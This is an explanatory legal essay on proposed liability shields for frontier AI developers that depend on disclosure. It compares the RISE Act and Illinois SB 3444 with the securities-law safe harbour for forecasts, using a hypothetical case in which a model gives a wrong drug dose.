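# Liability shields for frontier AI developers that depend on disclosure

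## Liability for AI harm and the proposed exchange

A liability shield is a rule that bars or limits lawsuits against a party that meets stated conditions. Lawmakers in Congress and Illinois have proposed shields for AI developers, including the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A central condition is that the developer publish accurate information about how it trained and tested a model and about the model's known limits. In return, it would be protected from some lawsuits over the model's errors. Publishing false information would leave it open to suit. The closest working precedent is in American securities law, which since 1995 has protected public companies from private suits over forecasts that prove wrong.

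How much an injured person would lose under such a shield depends on what claims they could bring without it. For now, tort law governs most of these claims. Its rules, which are largely made by judges and vary from state to state, let people seek compensation for injuries that others cause.

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model for the right dose of a blood thinner for an elderly patient with weak kidneys. The model gives a dose several times too high, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. The patient can sue the doctor for malpractice and may also sue the developer. Similar cases predate today's chatbots. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes suits by patients whose doctors had consulted software on care decisions, including medication regimens. Those patients sued the developer over faulty design, the doctor for trusting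 the result, or both.

### Suing a developer today

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. A bleed easily meets the last requirement, but lost money or distress alone often would not, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid those harms only in narrow circumstances.

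In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), doctors had followed the output of a cardiac health program. The court held that the developer owed no duty of care over diagnosis because its licence left final responsibility for reading scans and making diagnoses with the clinic, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. A developer that sells to hospitals may therefore be able to protect itself partly by contract, without legislation.

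Breach is harder to show from outside because the patient needs to know what the developer tested, what it found and what it did about the findings, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files. She can get it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleged in its suit that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, and pointed to the safety scorecard it publishes. Developers therefore already use public statements about testing as evidence of care, which gives plaintiffs a reason to attack those statements.

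The patient must then show that the breach caused her injury. If the developer carelessly skipped a test on dosing questions, she must show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that plaintiffs will often be unable to prove this because AI models are opaque, and he favours strict liability, which requires no showing of carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax the requirement when the carelessness is plain. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that a jury may infer causation when an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a particular mishap and that mishap then happened. This would help the patient a good deal if she could prove the carelessness.

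Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. Under California's standard jury instruction on one type of design defect, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof in this way greatly helps a patient who cannot see the developer's files.

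Her difficulty is that a model may not be a "product." Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A federal trial court in Florida, however, treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another suit over a teenager's suicide. *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* raises the same doubt about software that supports clinical decisions, whose mistakes might bring strict liability or might fall under the negligence standards that have traditionally governed errors of diagnosis and treatment. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would have state legislatures settle the question by declaring frontier models to be products. Legislatures are therefore receiving some proposals to expand developers' liability and others to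 limit it.

Misrepresentation concerns what the developer told people. Suppose the developer published a model card, a public document describing a model's training data sources, evaluation, intended uses and limits. In it, the developer claimed that pharmacists had checked the model's answers to ten thousand dosing questions, but no such check took place. A plaintiff must generally prove a false statement of an important fact, reliance on it, and harm as a result. Fraud also requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, while negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness. The patient never read the model card, but the doctor did. When the injury is physical, the common law can let a third person sue if the speaker should have expected the false information to endanger them.

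A model's answer can itself count as a misrepresentation. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, cites the case of a Canadian airline held liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot told a customer. A legislature that wanted to shield wrong answers from liability while punishing false statements would have to decide which rule applies to such a case.

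### The exchange

Under the proposed exchange, the developer would be protected from liability for predictive errors but would remain liable for false statements about its training data or methods. The patient would therefore lose her claim over the wrong dose and keep her claim over the false model card. The dosing case falls within the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would give developers conditional immunity for errors when licensed professionals use their models. In Illinois, SB 3444 would make protection from liability for catastrophic harms depend partly on published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

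"Predictive error" here can mean either an output error or a failed forecast. An output error is a wrong answer or action by the model, such as the excessive dose. A failed forecast is a developer's wrong prediction about its model, such as a statement that it expects dosing mistakes in fewer than one in ten thousand answers. Securities law protects failed forecasts, while the RISE Act is aimed at output errors.

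The office of the sponsor, Senator Lummis, defends the trade in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*. It argues that disclosure would let doctors and lawyers make informed choices about the tools they use, and that they would be responsible for the advice they give. That is a heavy burden for a doctor, who would have to read and understand the model card and spot the one wrong dose among many correct ones.

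A stronger argument is that lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that tests for dosing errors and records the results can cite its diligence in court, but the patient's lawyers can use the same records to prove causation. They can also use them to show that the company knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive to stay ignorant is especially worrying in AI, because the companies hold so much of the knowledge about the risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) likewise complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little for outsiders to verify safety claims or to establish liability after harm.

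None of this is a direct argument for a liability shield. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and concludes that regulation before harm occurs is necessary in any case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a narrower bargain, in which a company can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, gathered comments on AI accountability and found opinion split. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* records doubts about safe harbours for AI companies, and support for protecting researchers and perhaps some auditors who evaluate AI systems in good faith.

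### How much a shield takes from the plaintiff

Liability shields vary greatly in strength. Immunity ends the claim, so the patient would recover nothing from the developer even if she could prove carelessness, a defect and that the dose directly caused the bleed. Courts also tend to rule on immunity early, often before discovery, so she may never learn what the developer's tests had shown.

Under an affirmative defence, the plaintiff's claim can proceed unless the developer proves facts that defeat it, such as having published an accurate model card before release and kept it up to date. The plaintiff can usually demand documents and contest that proof. If the defence fails, the case continues. If it succeeds, the plaintiff loses as completely as under immunity, but later and at greater cost to both sides.

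A rebuttable presumption takes the least away from the patient. The court would assume that a developer that met the disclosure terms had also used reasonable care, but the patient could overturn that assumption with evidence, such as an internal message about dosing errors that nobody fixed. The developer's protection is light only if she can obtain such a message. A presumption can also favour the injured. In the stronger version of a rule that Ramakrishnan proposes, a developer whose model clearly malfunctioned would have to prove that it had been careful.

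Once a statute attaches conditions, these labels matter less than who has to prove whether the developer met them. If the developer must prove that it did, an immunity works much like an affirmative defence. If the patient must prove that it didn't, without access to the developer's files, an immunity with the same conditions protects the developer far more.

### Why securities law is the model

Buyers of securities, such as shares and bonds, depend heavily on what a company reveals about itself. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. Public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, and short reports when something important happens. The SEC can take action against a company that misleads investors, and investors can also sue.

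The usual private claim is a securities fraud suit under Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against deception. An investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the investor relied on the statement in buying or selling. "Material" means that a reasonable investor would very likely have thought the matter important. The investor must also prove loss causation, which means that the misstatement, rather than a general market slump, directly caused the fall in value (DLA Piper, 2026). One investor's loss rarely justifies the expense of a suit, so most are class actions, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who traded during the period in question. The combined claim can be very large.

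Forecasts fitted badly into this system. If a company forecast that sales would rise by a fifth and they fell instead, the share price would drop and investors would sue, claiming that managers had never believed the forecast. Companies protested that hindsight made honest mistakes look like fraud, and that it was safest to publish no forecasts. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, or PSLRA, which made investor suits harder to bring and created the securities safe harbour for forecasts. The act aimed to improve markets "by encouraging companies to disclose forward-looking information", according to the congressional report quoted in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*.

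Companies are still making a version of that complaint. Bloomberg Government reports in *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) that companies recently told the SEC that the risk sections of annual reports had grown much longer because long lists of risks deter opportunistic suits, and that shareholders got little use from them. The companies asked for new safe harbours, while investors argued for keeping robust disclosure. Both sides have money at stake, but if the companies are even partly right, the fear of lawsuits can lead them to pad their reports as well as leave out forecasts.

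Some writers have already proposed applying securities law's duty to disclose to AI, but without its liability shield. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, require a bulletin when one occurs, and add a standing section on AI to annual reports. The AI Disclosures Project, to which they belong, makes the same case in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, published in Asimov's Addendum. Strauss and colleagues also want more enforcement against misleading claims about AI, and they cite a rise in securities class actions over such claims from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024. They worried that the reporting rules did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies. The case for extending the other half of the 1995 bargain to AI, protection from suit in return for candour, is best treated as an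 argument to be tested.

A shield for output errors would reach well beyond the securities safe harbour it borrows from. That safe harbour blocks only claims by investors harmed by what a company said, such as a failed forecast, whereas the patient's injury comes from the AI model's output. A drug company's shareholders can lose their suit over a missed sales forecast while patients go on suing over the drug, and nobody thinks an accurate annual report should stop those patients.

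A legislature that still wanted to try the exchange would have to decide what a developer must publish, and how specific its warnings must be, to earn protection. It would also have to decide whether the shield covers the model's answers, the developer's forecasts, or both, and whether a plaintiff must prove that the developer knew a statement was false or only that it was careless. The wording of the law could not settle whether developers would disclose more or merely pad their model cards, whether the suits it prevented would be weak or strong, or how anyone outside the company would detect a false claim about training data if courts dismissed cases before discovery. Someone would also still need to pay for the patient's care and have a reason to prevent another dosing error.

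## How the securities safe harbour works

Congress passed the 1995 safe harbour after an earlier one had failed. In 1979 the SEC adopted Rule 175, which protected company forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The rule covered only statements in certain SEC filings, so a chief executive who repeated a forecast on a call with analysts had no protection. Defendants and most courts rarely relied on it, according to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, largely because it did not stop investors from suing. A judge can seldom decide before discovery whether a forecast had a reasonable basis, because that depends on how the company arrived at it.

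Judges had meanwhile developed their own doctrine, known as "bespeaks caution", which lets a court dismiss a claim over a forecast if the company gave enough warning alongside it. Courts still apply it, mainly to statements that the 1995 act doesn't cover.

Some members of Congress wanted to extend Rule 175's approach to every kind of statement, without requiring warnings, and others wanted no safe harbour at all. Judge Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher, Brian v. Baxter Int'l Inc*, described the result as a compromise that got the bill passed but had little content. Companies could protect their forecasts by attaching warnings, and courts have argued since about how good those warnings must be.

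President Clinton vetoed the bill. The SEC's *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) quotes his veto message, in which he supported protection for reasonable forecasts but objected to "closing the courthouse door on investors who have legitimate claims". He also thought the explanatory statement that congressional negotiators had attached to the bill weakened its requirement for warnings. Judges would treat that statement as a guide to what Congress meant. Both houses overrode the veto, and the act took effect on December 22, 1995.

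### Who and what the safe harbour covers

The rule is now codified at 15 U.S.C. § 78u–5, and a court can apply it as a series of questions. Suppose the company behind the dosing model is publicly traded and forecasts in a press release that its sales to hospitals will grow by a fifth. Sales fall short, and investors sue.

A court would first check whether the safe harbour covers the speaker, and then consider the forecast. The safe harbour covers companies that are already subject to the SEC's reporting requirements when they speak, and their officers, directors and employees. It also covers outside reviewers whom the company hires to speak for it, and underwriters, the banks that sell its securities, when they pass on its information. The developer in the example qualifies. A privately held developer would not, however candid it was, presumably because investors would have no regular reports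 to check its statements against.

The statement must also be forward-looking. The definition covers projections of revenue, earnings and other financial items, management's plans for future operations (including plans for products), statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. A statement in the present tense can qualify. When the drug maker Ivax announced that its unusual challenges were "now behind us", Judge Cox (1999) treated the remark as a forecast in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, because only later events could show whether it was true.

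A sales forecast fits the definition most easily. The developer's forecast of how often its model will make dosing mistakes fits less well, because it is not a financial item and may be neither a plan nor an assumption behind one. If Congress reused this definition for AI, much of what developers predict about safety could fall outside it.

The safe harbour excludes some companies and some transactions unless the SEC decides otherwise. Congress did not give its reasons in the statute, but most of the exclusions appear to be for cases where investors tend to have little to check a forecast against, or where the speaker has an unusual motive to mislead them.

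| What the statute excludes | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Companies with certain convictions, or government orders over securities fraud, in the previous three years | They have recently given investors cause to distrust them |
| Initial public offerings | Buyers have no record of earlier forecasts to go by, and the company has every reason to oversell |
| Tender offers, in which a bidder asks shareholders directly to sell | Shareholders must decide by a deadline, often on the word of the two sides in a takeover fight |
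| Going-private deals | Insiders may be buying out the public, and a gloomy forecast lowers the price they pay |
| Financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules | Investors treat these as a record of fact |
| Penny stocks and "blank check" companies, which raise money before they have a business | Few analysts follow them, and fraud has been common |
| Partnerships, limited liability companies, direct investment programmes and "rollups" that combine partnerships | Investors often cannot easily sell, and no active market tests the forecasts |
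| Mutual funds and other investment companies | Separate rules govern what they tell investors |
| Reports by holders of large stakes in a company | The holder is disclosing its own stake and intentions, which it knows |

The safe harbour would not protect the developer's forecast if it appeared in the prospectus for the company's initial public offering. A new AI model resembles a new listing in that users have no history of the developer's claims about it. The basic terms of the proposed exchange don't account for this similarity.

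A company is not automatically liable when a forecast excluded from the safe harbour proves wrong. The Ninth Circuit's *Securities—Forward-Looking Statements*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, still requires the investor to prove that the speaker disbelieved the forecast, had no reasonable basis for it, or knew of undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it.

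The safe harbour also applies only to private suits. The SEC can bring an enforcement action over the same forecast, whatever warnings came with it. The safe harbour does not block claims under state law either, and some investors responded to the act by filing in state courts, until Congress barred most class actions of this kind in 1998. The gap would be much wider for AI because most claims by injured people arise under state tort law, so a federal shield limited to federal claims would protect developers from very little.

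The SEC can widen the safe harbour by rule. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has suggested another safe harbour for companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affected their business (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*).

### The routes to protection

A forward-looking statement that is still eligible after these questions can be protected because it carries warnings, because it is unimportant, or because the investor fails to prove what the speaker knew. The company needs only one of these, since the statute joins them with "or". The federal appeals court in New York gave that word its ordinary meaning in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), as the law firm Paul Weiss (2010) explains.

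To use the warning route, the company must identify the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make actual results differ materially from what it says. An executive speaking aloud can give a shorter warning and direct listeners to a written document with the details.

Executives at Baxter, the medical products company that investors sued in *Asher*, skipped that last step, but the court excused them. The investors claimed to have bought at a market price that the forecasts had inflated, not to have heard the executives speak. Easterbrook reasoned that if a market price reflects a company's forecasts, it must also reflect the company's published warnings. That reasoning doesn't apply in a hospital, because no market price conveys a model card's warnings to a doctor who hasn't read it.

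The route for immaterial, or unimportant, statements rarely matters. An investor must already prove that a misstatement was material, so this route mostly repeats part of the ordinary claim.

The knowledge route protects a forecast even if it carries no warning, unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. If the statement came from the company, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved it and knew it was false or misleading. A sales analyst's knowledge is not enough. Recklessness is not enough either, though it is in most other securities fraud claims. If the developer's chief executive ignored a run of alarming sales reports and published the forecast anyway, investors might prove that she was reckless and still lose.

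### The pleading rule and the discovery stay

These protections would help companies less if investors could search their files before a judge considered whether the protections applied. Supporters of the PSLRA complained that lawyers sued within hours or days of a fall in the share price, demanded huge numbers of documents, and collected settlements from companies that wanted to avoid the cost. Opponents answered that the evidence did not support these complaints and that private suits deterred fraud.

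The act's pleading rule requires investors to identify each statement they claim was misleading, explain why it misled, and set out particular facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The act's discovery stay generally prevents investors from demanding documents while a motion to dismiss is pending, though a judge can allow specific requests needed to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice.

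When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case under the safe harbour, the judge must consider the company's warnings as well as the investors' complaint, provided that nobody seriously disputes what the warnings were. If the company instead seeks judgment at a later stage on the same ground, a further stay limits discovery to whether the safe harbour applies.

Together these rules require investors to show what an executive knew before they can see her emails. Within a year, the SEC's lawyers found that courts had so far let plaintiffs rewrite inadequate complaints, but warned that those without evidence might struggle to improve them without discovery. To succeed, plaintiffs usually need a source inside the company. Under similar rules, a patient challenging the claim that pharmacists had checked ten thousand dosing answers would probably need a former employee who knew that the check never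 happened.

### What counts as a meaningful warning

If the developer attached only a generic warning to its sales forecast, such as "actual results may differ from expectations, and all businesses face risks", almost no court would protect the forecast under the warning route. Easterbrook compared such language to telling the buyer to beware.

The developer might still win even if its warning is inadequate. In *Slayton*, American Express had told investors in 2001 that it expected smaller losses on its high-yield bonds, and the losses grew. According to SEC Actions' *Meaningful Cautionary Language Under the PSLRA*, the court found the company's warning to be boilerplate but affirmed the dismissal because the investors had not set out facts showing that anyone knew the forecast was false. An inadequate warning therefore harms a company much less than one might expect, because investors must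 still prove actual knowledge, which is hard to do.

Now suppose the developer gave a specific warning that one hospital chain, which provides a third of the developer's sales, may not renew a contract that ends in June. If the chain leaves and sales fall, the developer should be able to get the suit dismissed. It would probably also win if the chain stayed and sales fell because a rival cut its prices, even though the developer had not warned about rivals.

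*Ivax* is the main authority for that second result. In September 1996 the company forecast a quarterly loss of $43 million and listed several reasons, including high customer inventories and falling prices. The actual loss was $179 million, of which $104 million came from writing down goodwill, the value its accounts gave to acquired businesses beyond their identifiable assets. Ivax had not warned of a write-down. Judge Cox held that it didn't have to, because the statute requires companies to mention important factors, but not all of them. It was enough that Ivax had warned investors of risks about as significant as the one that materialised.

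*Asher* is less favourable to companies. For months, Baxter forecast that its 2002 revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens". In July 2002 it published disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. The investors said Baxter had kept quiet about several problems, including a sterility failure at a factory that had cost it more than $10 million. Baxter's warnings filled a long paragraph about interest rates, competition, regulation, manufacturing capacity and currency movements, among other risks.

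Easterbrook accepted that Baxter's warnings were more than boilerplate, because parts of them were specific to the company. He also accepted that a company need not predict what will actually go wrong. But it must name the principal risks it faces when it makes the forecast, and naming its lines of business is not enough, since any company could do that. Baxter had also left its warnings unchanged after the sterility failure and after closing low-cost plants. The court could not tell from the complaint whether the warnings had covered Baxter's principal risks at the time, so it sent the case back for discovery.

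This is hard to reconcile with two features of the statute. Congress imposed no duty to update a forecast, yet a company that keeps repeating one apparently needs to keep its warnings current. The warning route is also supposed to let judges dismiss weak cases early, which is difficult if they need internal documents to find out what the principal risks were. Easterbrook conceded much of this, writing that the safe harbour cannot be safe unless companies can tell in advance what to say, and that they cannot work this out from the word "meaningful".

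He also considered what a useful warning would contain. Baxter could have published the range of growth rates it thought likely and the odds of a result near the bottom of that range. The court did not require this. Some risks, such as a vote in Congress, are hard to express as probabilities, and detailed assumptions can help competitors more than shareholders. A company faced with too much paperwork may also stop forecasting. AI developers have less of an excuse for not giving probabilities. A test of ten thousand dosing questions produces an error rate, and the developer can calculate how uncertain that rate is, at least for questions like those in the test.

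*In re Harman* (2015) was closer to *Asher* than to *Ivax*. Harman made car navigation devices and other products. The suit alleged that the company and three officers had propped up its share price with misleading statements about its finances (Judge Rogers, 2015). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. revived the suit, holding that warnings must be specific to the company and tailored to the particular forecast (Simpson Thacher, *D.C. Circuit*, 2015). Its other main point was that warnings cannot be meaningful if they fail to account for what has already happened (Pillsbury, *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in PSLRA Safe Harbor*, 2015).

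### Forecasts that the speaker knew to be false

Suppose the developer's chief executive privately thinks the hospital chain is almost certain to leave and expects sales to fall. She publishes the forecast of growth anyway, with the specific warning attached.

Under *Ivax*, she and the company are protected. Cox wrote that if the warning is meaningful, the defendants' state of mind is irrelevant. The investors in that case asked to add material which they said showed that Ivax's managers already knew in September that a write-down was coming. The court refused because the material would have made no difference.

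Critics call this a licence to lie. The SEC objected more narrowly when the investors asked for a rehearing, arguing that a warning should not count as meaningful if the company knowingly leaves out a fact so important that it far outweighs every risk on the list. In a two-page order, *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit said it had not considered this argument because nobody had raised it when the case was first before the judges.

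The reply to the critics is that the statute joins the two routes with "or", so a speaker needs to satisfy only one. The knowledge route already protects a speaker unless investors can prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. If that knowledge also defeated the warning route, the warning route would protect nobody else, and Congress would have had no reason to write it. The explanatory statement that had troubled Clinton says directly that courts should not examine the speaker's state of mind under the warning route. This is also more practical, because a judge can read a warning on the day a motion is filed, while finding out what an executive believed usually takes discovery.

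This is a good argument for keeping the two routes separate, but a weaker one for the result in *Ivax*. The statute still requires a company to name important factors, and a company that expects a $104 million write-down but warns only about prices and inventories has arguably left out the most important one. A court can reach that conclusion by asking what the main risks were, as the court did in *Asher*, without deciding whether anyone lied. What the managers knew then matters only as evidence of what those risks were.

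No court has settled for the whole country whether a meaningful warning protects a speaker who knows a statement is false. The SEC filed a brief in *Slayton* on what makes a warning meaningful, and Pillsbury's *Second Circuit Provides Guidance as to When a Cautionary* (2010) found that the ruling supported the agency's analysis in certain respects. But the Second Circuit had already found the warning to be boilerplate, so it did not have to decide whether a meaningful one would have protected such a speaker. Harman asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may consider a company's knowledge when they assess its warnings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, as SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System* records.

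Even on the stricter reading, the safe harbour probably protects the chief executive in the example from investors' claims, because she named the right risk and concealed only how likely she thought it was. The SEC could still pursue her. Lawmakers who did not want this result for AI could change "or" to "and", so that protection required both a specific warning and an honest belief in the forecast. A developer that listed the dangers well would then still be unprotected if it predicted an error rate that it knew to be too low. More cases would depend on what people inside the company believed, which would mean more discovery.

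### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

In the last version of the example, the developer again warns that the hospital chain may not renew, but the chain has already given notice that it is leaving.

Judge Mendoza (2026) considered this kind of warning for the Ninth Circuit in *Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc*. Funko sells vinyl figurines of film and television characters, some of which become unsellable when fashions change. In four filings during 2022, it told investors that it *could* end up with excess inventory and might have to write it down. The investors alleged that it already had a serious problem. They had no access to Funko's files, so much of their complaint relied on its staff, who said that the company had destroyed no unsellable stock in two years and that a new Arizona warehouse was so disorganised that workers searched for missing goods 120 times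 a day. One supervisor estimated that 30 percent of the stock sent there was unsellable. Funko eventually wrote off tens of millions of dollars' worth of inventory, and its shares lost more than half their value.

The lower court had treated the warnings as forward-looking and dismissed the claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the decision. Mendoza reasoned that a warning that something might happen implies that it has not happened yet. This is a claim about the present, so the safe harbour does not cover it. The investors could therefore rely on deliberate recklessness, which is enough for ordinary misstatements, and did not have to meet the actual knowledge standard. In September 2026 the court denied a rehearing and added a passage stressing that Funko's harms had already occurred and were continuing when the company described them as risks.

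The ruling built on two earlier ones. In the first, Alphabet had discovered a bug that exposed users' data and then warned about privacy problems in general terms. In the second, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained some data and then warned that outsiders *could* misuse data. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook case but dismissed it in 2024 without a decision.

Companies dislike the result, and the securities industry's trade group, SIFMA, backed the request for a rehearing (SIFMA, *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko*, 2026). The defence lawyer Lyle Roberts thinks the ruling largely defeats the purpose of the safe harbour (*Growing Exceptions, Shrinking PSLRA Safe Harbor*, 2026). He points out that nearly every suit over a forecast alleges that the company left out some fact that undermined it, so if leaving out a present fact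 turns a forecast into a statement about the present, hardly any forecast is safe. He argues that *Slayton* dealt with such omissions properly, by requiring investors to prove actual knowledge.

Roberts is right that investors now have a reason to attack a company's warnings instead of its forecasts, but the ruling is narrower than he suggests. It concerns warnings that describe an existing problem as a possible one, which a bare forecast of sales growth does not do. The court also rejected several of the investors' other claims. It held that calling the inventory "generally high quality" was too vague to be false, and that Funko's warnings about upgrading its software were not false.

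In this last version, the outcome for the developer would depend on where investors sued. In the Ninth Circuit, they could sue over the warning itself and would need to show only recklessness. A court that followed *Harman* would probably find that the warning was not meaningful, but investors suing over the sales forecast would still have to prove that an executive knew the forecast was false. Some courts would be more lenient toward the developer. In a 2015 ruling on the restaurant company Yum! Brands, quoted in Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, the court took the view that risk warnings concern only the future and are not meant to tell investors about current harm.

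AI developers often use warnings of this kind. The developer of the dosing model might write in its model card that the model "may occasionally give incorrect doses". If the developer's tests had already found a wrong dose in one out of fifty answers, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that warning would be a misleading statement about the present, and the developer could not defend it as a forecast.

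## Bills that would shield AI developers who disclose

Senator Lummis introduced the RISE Act in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, and State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. If a developer publishes certain documents, both bills would shield it from liability for errors in its AI's output, but not for failed forecasts. The RISE Act deals with everyday professional mistakes, such as a wrong dose, while SB 3444 deals with disasters.

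### What the RISE Act protects

The RISE Act would make a developer immune from civil liability for a model's errors when a "learned professional" uses the model to serve a client. Learned professionals have specialised training and a licence, owe their clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgment when they use tools. The hospital doctor who asks about the blood thinner would qualify. The developer would not be immune if the patient asked the same model at home and took the dose it suggested.

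The words about independent judgment could matter in court. If the doctor has stopped checking the model's answers and copies whatever dose appears on the screen, the patient could argue that the doctor falls outside the definition, so the developer isn't immune. The developer would reply that its protection can't depend on the habits of doctors it never meets. The developer probably has the better argument, because the bill's sponsor wants patients to sue doctors who fail to check. The Office of Senator Lummis describes the bill as confirming that professionals must verify a system's outputs themselves.

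The bill does not limit whose claims it blocks. If an engineer uses a model that miscalculates a bridge's load and the bridge collapses, the drivers on it could not sue the developer, even though they were never the engineer's clients. The engineer probably couldn't sue either. A defendant who pays for an injury can often recover part of the money from others who helped cause it, but the immunity appears broad enough to bar that claim too.

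The definition of "error" broadly covers any output, action, recommendation or important omission that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. Negligence law requires developers to guard against foreseeable harm, so the immunity removes the claims that patients would otherwise have the best chance of winning. This part of the definition excludes unforeseeable errors, but few patients could win a negligence case over one.

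An error also includes a product's failure to do something that it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing". Suppose the doctor asks the model whether it can adjust doses for weak kidneys, and it wrongly answers that it can. Without the RISE Act, the patient might sue over that answer as a misrepresentation, as the Canadian airline's customer did over its chatbot's answer. Under the Act, the model's failure to adjust the dose is an error, and the developer is immune.

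The shield therefore covers some false statements, which the basic exchange was supposed to leave open to suit. The developer could argue that it covers more. If the developer's brochure advertises kidney adjustments, the statement is the developer's own, but a product sold under that brochure arguably makes the same statement "implicitly". If that argument succeeded, the patient could not sue the developer for being careless about whether the brochure was true. A developer that knew the brochure was false could still face a suit, because the bill preserves state-law claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

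### What the developer must publish

Before deploying the product, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification and keep both current. Besides the usual contents, the model card must cover the product's performance and the safeguards against errors. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers.

That comparison with peers could raise disclosure standards or keep them low. If one large developer began to publish error rates for each medical specialty, its rivals might have to do the same to keep their immunity. But two vague pages would be enough if no developer published more. The bill does not define a developer's peers or specify whether the developer must match the best of them or only the average, and no agency would set a minimum.

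The model specification is the text that shapes how the product behaves for all its users. It includes the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user types anything), any guiding document the developer used in training, and the instructions it gave to people who rated the model's answers. The dosing model's system prompt, for example, might tell it always to give a specific number rather than decline to answer. A doctor who knew that would have good reason to trust the number less. Securities law has no comparable requirement, since a company that forecasts its sales does not have to publish what its managers tell the sales staff.

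A developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. The instruction about giving a number affects safety, so the developer could not properly redact it. But the developer makes this judgment itself, and the bill assigns no one to review its reasons. A doctor who can't see the redacted text has no basis for disputing them.

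The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails, and the uses it suits. Of the bill's provisions, this one most resembles the meaningful cautionary statement in securities law. A developer that tests its model on dosing questions will have more known limitations to report than one that doesn't.

Disclosure under the RISE Act would be voluntary. A developer that published nothing would face no penalty, and it would face the same lawsuits as it does now. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called the act the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional shield with a transparency mandate, but "mandate" is too strong.

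### Late updates and recklessness

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way in which the product fails. Suppose it learns on March 1 that the model recommends excessive doses for patients with weak kidneys, and it publishes nothing. A patient injured on March 20 cannot use this rule to defeat the immunity because the deadline has not passed. A patient injured on April 10 can defeat it only by proving that the missing update caused her injury. She would have to show that her doctor would have read the revised documents and changed the prescription. The developer would therefore face little risk from outdated model cards if nobody at the hospital reads them.

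The 30-day period begins at discovery, so it may never begin for a developer that never tests for overdoses. The immunity would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but not remove it, because developers would have less reason to fear their own test results.

The bill also withholds immunity for recklessness and wilful misconduct. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known or obvious serious risk. This exception may help the patient injured on March 20 more than the update rule does, because the developer had known about the overdoses for almost three weeks and left the model running. The bill gives the developer 30 days to revise documents, and a court need not accept the developer's argument that this also allowed it to keep supplying a product it knew was dangerous.

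In one respect, this exclusion makes the RISE Act stricter on developers than the securities safe harbour is on companies, because a company does not lose its protection for recklessness alone.

### Whether a false model card ends the immunity

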